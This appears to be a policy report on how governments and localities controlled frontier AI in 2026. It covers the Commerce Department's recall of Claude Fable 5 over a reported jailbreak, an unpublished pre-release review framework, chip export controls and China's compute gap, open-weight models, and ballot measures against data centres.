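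By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier and wider access to important new models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials see its threat reports before publication. It will set up teams and set aside computing power for government research. It will also help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Separately, the company began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks. They would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs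 and how easily others could discover it.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. The more telling concession is in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in part in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models. Anthropic thus accepted a government role in its releases two weeks after refusing a request to hold back a product.

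### OpenAI waits for approval

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. The preview opened to around 20 companies on 26 June. The Commerce Department later cleared a wider release, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

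Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to move slowly. In April, Anthropic had limited the first Mythos to selected organisations without being ordered to. But a company that only wants a cautious launch does not need officials to approve each customer.

If labs wait for permission that no law requires, the government has de facto licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to describing how it works in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Although the order of 2 June created no penalty for staying out of the scheme, every other lab could see from the letter to Anthropic what the penalty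 might be.

### The rules that only the companies have seen

At the end of July, officials finished the framework that Trump had asked for. According to Fortune (2026), they presented it at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios, whose reporting Protect Democracy cites in its court filing.

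People briefed on the meetings have described parts of the framework. It applies to closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but apparently doesn't define "advanced" or the threat precisely. During a 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use of it. Restricting employees' use could slow research at a lab that relies on its newest models for that work. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

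Protect Democracy asked the federal government for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September after receiving nothing. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The government still refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

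The White House did have to list the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The only document listed on its legal authority is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI labs, name the partners that officials had cleared to use a model before its release. Officials said they kept these secret because the names come from the labs' confidential customer lists.

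The emails run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview opened, to 17 September. They support Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval and show that officials were still approving customers more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. The government also claimed that disclosure could do grave damage to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the remark in August that the material was unclassified.

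In the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and surveys what remains unknown about it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Under a published licensing law, developers would at least know which models need approval, who decides and how to appeal. Companies that were not at the August meeting have no way to find this out, although the same officials may one day ask for their models.

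### Foreign users had no say

Lutnick's order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. When the department eased the block on Mythos 5, it gave American organisations access first. On 30 June, after the controls had been lifted, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad.

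Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Ball and adds that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. PPC Land reported that on 1 June the European Commission had announced an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

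The practical loss may have been smaller than these reports suggest. Mythos 5 was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it, so allies who had come to depend on Mythos must have been using the April version. Lutnick's order did not cover that version, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available. But allied governments learned that Washington could cut them off in an evening, without consulting them, over a dispute they had no part in. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

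Trump had recognised the same danger to the United States a week earlier, when he told national security agencies in a memorandum of 5 June to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American missions depend on. The United States can write that condition into its contracts with American labs, but most other governments lack comparable bargaining power because the labs must obey the US government first. Even the August framework leaves allies uncertain, because the White House will not say whether any foreign government is among the trusted partners.

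### Whose judgement was it?

The order came after Amazon's researchers found the flaw and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with the White House. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said this was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences, had no formal part in the decision, because an "is informed" letter does not require their approval.

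Both accounts can be true, since a tip can prompt an official assessment. But Anthropic released Fable on a Tuesday and received the letter that Friday, which left little time for one. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, when Lutnick acted on 12 June, he either overruled his department's experts, did not ask them, or acted before his department had the evidence.

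Governments learn of many dangers from companies, so relying on a tip is not a failure in itself. Amazon also had reason to be careful, because it was an investor and stood to lose from a recall. The weakness is in checking what a company says. A government that can't do this quickly must either ignore a warning that may be right or act on one that may be exaggerated. Companies will also notice that a report of a jailbreak can take a rival's best product off the market.

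The government's capacity to check models is limited in places. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps run the new testing process, but the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The government also depended on Anthropic for the remedy. Officials and Anthropic's engineers reviewed the evidence together for two weeks, but the company trained the classifier that ended the dispute.

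### Should a state have this power?

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block frontier models that independent experts found unacceptably dangerous. The experts' tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supports giving the government this power, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

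There is a strong case for letting governments recall a model. A lab loses money when it delays a launch, so it should not be the only judge of whether its product is safe. Testing before release will miss some problems. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding Amazon's technique. Someone must therefore be able to act after release, and in an emergency no legislature could act fast enough. A recall is also far more useful for a model that a company runs on its own servers than for most dangerous products, because the company can withdraw the model within hours.

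Most of the objections concern how the government used the power. Lutnick set no standard that another lab could follow. Every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so a rule against all jailbreaks would ban every model. A workable rule has to say how serious a jailbreak must be to violate it. Anthropic has proposed a scale for this, though companies should not be the only ones to write it. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But without a published standard, a lab can't fix a problem before the letter arrives, and a court has little to judge the decision against.

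The order immediately raised suspicions of favouritism. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic in February, publicly celebrated the order. Two weeks later the government also restricted a launch by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which makes a pure vendetta less likely. The government had also made a request to Anthropic before issuing the order, and the two companies' different answers may explain much of their different treatment. Still, Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns that this administration has a record of playing companies off against one another. Officials who approve customers privately, under rules that outsiders cannot read, could favour a friendly company without leaving evidence.

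The damage to American exports is harder to measure. The block lasted 18 days, and Fable returned to the same customers. But any business abroad that builds on an American model now has to plan for the risk of losing it without notice. Mayer Brown's lawyers warn that the letter's reasoning could extend to almost any AI service that foreigners use over the internet.

Some critics object to the power itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a significant step towards political and centralised control over advanced computing, though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting such controls with its warnings. Better procedure would do less to address his worry, because a statute would make the power permanent.

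The US government was clearly decisive in June over a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and it changed how at least two frontier labs release their models. It could do so because both labs are American and keep their best models on their own servers. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them, and the August framework exempts open-weight models. Officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Even if they did, the government could act only before publication, and only against developers within its reach.

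## Control over chips: Washington, Beijing and published models

Washington ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. It cannot give that order to a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou, but it can make chips harder for that lab to get.

Governments can control chips more easily than software. Anyone can copy a file and send it abroad, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. Only a few companies make the best ones. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because they give off so much heat that analysts can use satellite photographs of a building's cooling equipment to estimate how many are running.

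### Which government can block which step

The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Both need a US licence to sell their best chips in China. Washington cannot stop Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, from designing its own chips, but it can interfere with their manufacture.

Chip factories use lithography machines to print designs onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced kind, so the Dutch government can block their sale, and it has kept them out of China under American pressure. The research group Epoch AI, which published an analysis of Huawei's plans in 2026, does not expect China to make equivalents until after 2030.

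TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese one. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its leading production process, compared with about 224 million on the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC. Washington also has some power over it through the foreign direct product rule, which can require an American licence for a chip made abroad if American technology or equipment went into making it.

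The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the supply, so the South Korean and American governments can both restrict it. American export rules have covered HBM since December 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce it, and Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's output.

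Foreign governments have the least control over packaging, the last step in chipmaking, in which a manufacturer joins processors and memory on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028, and Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from putting more silicon into each package. But bigger packages fail more often in production, and each failure wastes more good parts.

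### Four years of changing rules

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the long-term aim as limiting the compute Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

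Nvidia kept selling in China by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration halted sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China also had leverage. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia's sales resume to get China to restart shipments of materials that American supply chains depend on.

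In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and new controls on some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The next change, in January 2026, concerned two much better chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. BIS had effectively presumed that it would refuse any application to sell them in China, but it now began to consider each application separately. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, that the buyers screened their users and that an independent American tester had checked the products.

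Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records in November that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

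The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as Nvidia's older H100, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, so the approved sales would have roughly matched all the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026, fewer than the companies had applied to sell, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

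But very few of the chips seem to have arrived. The records, dated 11 May, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping them, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. Few chips arrived partly because Beijing had its own reasons for keeping them out.

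Washington tightened the rules again on 19 November. Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls by renting American chips in other countries over the internet. BIS had long held that using a computer remotely is not an export, so the new rule controls who can receive the chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to receive advanced chips if the seller knows that the centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

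The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, five months after the government used export controls to shut down Fable.

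BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This is an odd thing for a bureau to say about its own regulation, and it suggests that other parts of the administration wanted tighter controls than the officials who had been approving sales did.

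### Smuggled parts and rented chips

Much of Huawei's chip output has depended on foreign parts. Technicians who took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 430,000 of these would use memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, and another 80,000 would use memory smuggled since then. About a third of the chips would therefore use foreign memory, though Epoch AI calls the exact mix uncertain. Half of the chips would use a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume.

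Smugglers may also move complete chips. Johnson describes reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says it takes its duty to obey American export law "extremely seriously", according to an Associated Press report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee says some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed Nvidia about chips reaching China. So far these are suspicions and open inquiries, and they don't establish how many chips reached China.

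Renting compute through the cloud was legal, and just as hard to measure. In May 2026 *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that no rule capped how much Chinese customers could rent, even on Nvidia's newest chips, and that cloud companies did not publish the amount or, as far as its author knew, report it to the government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must, if it wants to enforce its existing policies. Until it does, officials cannot say how much compute a Chinese lab is using, which is a serious weakness in a policy meant to limit that compute.

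### How large the gap is

The controls have left China far behind in making chips. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4 per cent, and the top of Epoch AI's range is only 6 per cent. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory in 2028 as its whole domestic supply, its share would reach only about 11 per cent.

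One of China's largest AI data centres shows the same difference. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units at each building. They then estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Signs such as moving fans and water vapour above a tower suggested which ones were running.

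Cottier and Bye then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale four months before each building opened, and assumed those chips filled it. Because the estimate depends on so many assumptions, its error range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They also searched Chinese data centre hubs and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

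China does not seem to lack data centre buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States. Those totals include ordinary data centres as well as AI sites, so the comparison is loose. China is much further behind in chips, which Washington restricts.

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (June 2026) that open models were about a year behind. In September, Everlyn and colleagues placed China at the frontier, citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. These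 are loose judgements about different models, and McGuire was thinking of Mythos-level hacking, a harder standard than the benchmarks on which Chinese labs had been catching up. Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable on the findings that led to Fable's recall, but those covered a narrow set of tasks. A gap of some months to a year fits the evidence best.

Chinese labs have more chips to work with than Huawei's output alone, because they also use Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules changed, rented abroad or got from smugglers. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, still served most of its users on Western hardware in 2025, and that training its next model on Huawei chips had delayed that model.

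### Beijing's hold on its own companies

The Chinese government's control over chip purchases is the best-documented part of its power over AI companies. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), Beijing began allowing H200 imports for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, deciding on each licence individually. Most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China. James links this caution to China's effort to make its own semiconductors.

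Nvidia wanted to sell these chips and had American permission, and ByteDance and Tencent presumably wanted to use them in China. Beijing still decided how many could enter the country, which makes it a decisive actor in this report's sense. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, July 2026) attributes the negligible deliveries to continued scrutiny in Washington as well as Beijing.

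Z.ai, the lab behind the GLM models, reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre in July 2026 that contains only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it (James, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, 2026). The lab may be following a policy of buying Chinese, or it may have had little choice because Washington has blacklisted it. Most of the site's one-gigawatt capacity probably still lacks chips, since Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has 286 megawatts.

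Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. A government that makes labs use domestic chips therefore gives up some progress now for independence later. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on American policy, since each new US restriction makes domestic chips look safer.

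Since 2023, Beijing has also required companies to register generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the Chinese public. American officials obtained a similar check on new models only in the summer of 2026, through private requests and an unpublished framework. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* uses "state steering" to describe China's combination of registration, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, compute allocation and informal guidance from officials. It argues that Beijing has little need to seize its labs because it can already direct them in these ways.

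The essay describes what officials can do, and offers less evidence of how often they overrule a lab. It also identifies a limit on their power, which is that Chinese labs depend on talented engineers who could work elsewhere, on commercial customers and on freedom to experiment. Officials can make a lab obey, but the lab may fall behind if it loses its best researchers and spends its time reporting to officials.

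### Models that nobody can recall

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. U.S. chip controls may delay the training of such a model, but they don't stop users in other countries from downloading it once it is published. Beijing can order a lab not to publish its next model, but it can't withdraw one that is already on thousands of computers abroad.

US government pressure on American labs may make open models more popular. The Cairo Review warns that each time the government extends its control over releases, businesses have more reason to choose open models that it cannot switch off, particularly Chinese ones.

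Export controls are poorly suited to restricting published model weights. American rules generally exempt information freely available to the public, and a Chinese model entering the United States is not an American export. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points in the chain between the developer and the user.

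Distribution is one point where a government could intervene. Most people download open models from a few large websites, including the American site Hugging Face, which a legal order could force to remove a model. That would inconvenience ordinary users, but someone determined to get the model could find it on a foreign site or copy it from a colleague.

Cloud services give governments a better opportunity for control. The largest open models need expensive clusters of chips, so many businesses pay a cloud company to run the model for them. A government could forbid that company to host a particular model, or require it to check who is using one and for what. It could also forbid banks, hospitals or its own contractors to build a model into their products. These measures would work well against companies that regulators can find and that have a reputation to protect, but badly against a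 criminal group or foreign intelligence service that owns enough chips to run the model in private. Officials fear those users most.

In the United States, such restrictions also face constitutional problems, because courts applying the First Amendment are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unsettled whether model weights count as speech. Weights are unlike a book because no person wrote the numbers and hardly anyone can interpret them. But people publish them to share knowledge, and some courts in the 1990s treated encryption code as speech. Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech.

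Those protections would be demanding. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof. The unpublished August framework has no known appeal process, so extending it to open models would invite a lawsuit. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

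Foreign ownership may give Congress slightly more room to restrict published models. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data through the app. That reasoning is harder to apply to a downloaded model, which can run on an American server without sending anything to China. Congress would need another justification, such as the model's usefulness for cyberattacks, and would then have to explain why the law did not cover American models with the same ability.

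### Whether the hold on chips will last

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, which weakens chip controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports growing adoption of open models that need relatively little compute, and the first training runs on Chinese chips. But the most advanced models need ever more compute, which strengthens the controls. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030.

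Suppose one country has 25 times as much compute as another, about the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. Suppose also that the follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives for the world total since 2022, and, purely for illustration, that better methods each year cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third of the previous year's level. The follower's effective compute then grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3) and reaches the leader's present level after log 25 ÷ log 10 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

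On these assumptions, a very large lead in chips gives a fairly short lead in time, roughly as the comparison of Chinese and American models suggests. Doubling the ratio to 50 to 1 would add less than four months to the delay, while stopping the follower's compute from growing at all would lengthen it from 1.4 years to 2.9. Controls on lithography machines and memory, which limit how fast China can expand production, may therefore matter more in the long run than how many H200s Washington approves in a given year. The real delay could be shorter than calculated because followers also copy published methods and rent chips abroad.

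Chips remain valuable after training because every copy of a model needs them to run. RAND's commentary argued that America's advantage in total compute would matter more than a narrow lead on benchmarks, because it would determine how widely the country could use AI. If AI comes to do most economically and militarily important work, the number of chips a country can run will limit how much of that work it can do. Chip controls would then become more powerful as AI spread through the economy, even if every country had equally good models.

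Chip controls are much weaker at keeping one dangerous ability from spreading. McGuire values a long lead over China mainly because it gives the American government time to write sensible rules and fix its mistakes. In June 2026 he estimated that an open model as capable as Mythos was about eight months away. Once someone publishes such a model, an order to Anthropic will no longer keep that ability from anyone who has the chips to run it.

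## Control over land and electricity: the fight over data centres

Once a company has secured its chips, it needs a data centre to run them in. A large AI data centre requires land, a grid connection, cooling that may use a lot of water, and permits, so the company depends on whoever governs the place. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage planned a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that would cover 670 acres and need about 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, according to Ballotpedia News. If the campus drew that much all year, it would use about 31 terawatt-hours (3.5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours), as much as nearly three million American homes.

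Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that their share would pass 3 per cent by 2030, according to *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026). In the United States, data centres used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, and a report published by the US Department of Energy projected 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

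A data centre needs all of its power in one place, so it can strain the local grid even if these shares seem manageable. Before connecting it, the grid operator has to study whether the local lines and power plants can handle the load. If they can't, someone has to build new lines, transformers or generators, which often takes longer than building the data centre. A company can put gas turbines on its own site, but then it needs a gas supply and a permit for the pollution.

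### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them. The count comes from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia and is reported in Williams (2026), *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. They also defeated 13 proposals that would have helped developers, including four to rezone residential land for industry in Wilmington, Ohio.

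Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Many of the partial bans depend on size. Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres that use 25 megawatts or more, a limit equal to less than 1 per cent of the power planned for Port Washington. A small server building could still go ahead in Sunbury, but nothing on the scale that frontier labs want. Other towns set conditions. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on certain large developments, including any that need at least 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers who want tax breaks have to offer the village financial guarantees.

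Some of the votes have no legal force. Several Illinois measures only asked residents for their opinion, so Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the result by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In September, Ballotpedia expected 38 measures for the whole year, nine of them advisory, according to Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot, so most of this pressure came from residents rather than their councils.

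### How far a town's veto reaches

A binding ban can be hard to remove. In June, Monterey Park in California became the first American city to ban data centres by public vote, and only another vote can lift the ban, according to Governing.

Bans work less well against projects that have already started. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent of voters backed a ban that organisers hope will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect four Amazon buildings already under construction nearby (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Voters in Ashville, Ohio, voted to block a campus already under construction, but a developer with valid permits may ask a court to let it finish.

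A town's authority also ends at its boundary. The United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, and a developer turned away by one can try another, as long as electricity is available there. Harwood's voters declined to add an obstacle for developers. But the 125 local moratoriums in force in Ohio make finding a site harder, and each move to a new site delays a company.

State governments can close off much more land. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a statewide pause on data centre construction. For the first time since 1996, Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's main electricity company. Its members can influence whether that company builds power plants for data centres and whether households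 help pay for them. Ballotpedia News reports that campaigners in Ohio want a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but have moved their proposal to the 2027 ballot.

The industry tried to prevent these results. The political fund Leading the Future and its allied groups spent millions of dollars on the elections. The fund's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock writes that the spending achieved little. Voters overruled some of the world's richest companies on data centres in their own towns, though they had no vote on the release of Claude Fable 5 or the sale of chips to China.

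Their leverage over AI itself is much weaker. The reported measures covered issues such as energy, water, land and tax breaks, and none was meant to influence what a company trains or releases. A town can make AI more expensive or slow it down, but a company can run the same model in the next county.

### What Washington can override

The Trump administration wants data centres built quickly, but no federal official has general authority to approve them. The closest thing to a national regulator is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the transmission of electricity between states.

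On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their rules for connecting large users. These operators manage the high-voltage network across much of the country. The commission wanted them to study new connections faster and protect other customers from the cost of new lines. It also wanted rules for data centres built beside power plants, new services for users that can cut their consumption when power is short, and a way to study a data centre together with the plants that would supply it.

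The orders were milder than they sounded, because they did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the administration had asked for. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that this caution protected the commission, for now, from lawsuits over how far its authority extends. But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

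On 9 October FERC rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM, the operator whose grid serves Ohio and northern Virginia, cut off large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed a single one-year review that would cover both data centres and new power plants. It was one of five grid operators that filed reforms that month (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

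Even good rules for connecting to the grid can't help a developer whose town has refused to allow the data centre. The June orders also don't cover some of the places where companies are building fastest. Most of Texas has a separate grid largely outside FERC's authority, and Georgia does not belong to any of the six regional systems.

The federal government has more freedom on its own property, where a town's zoning rules generally don't bind it. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants. A developer on one of these sites may still need power lines that cross other people's land.

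Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order a power plant to run in an emergency. The Department of Energy used this power in 2025 to stop a coal plant in Michigan from closing on schedule. Such orders temporarily keep electricity on the grid, but they can't make a local council issue a building permit.

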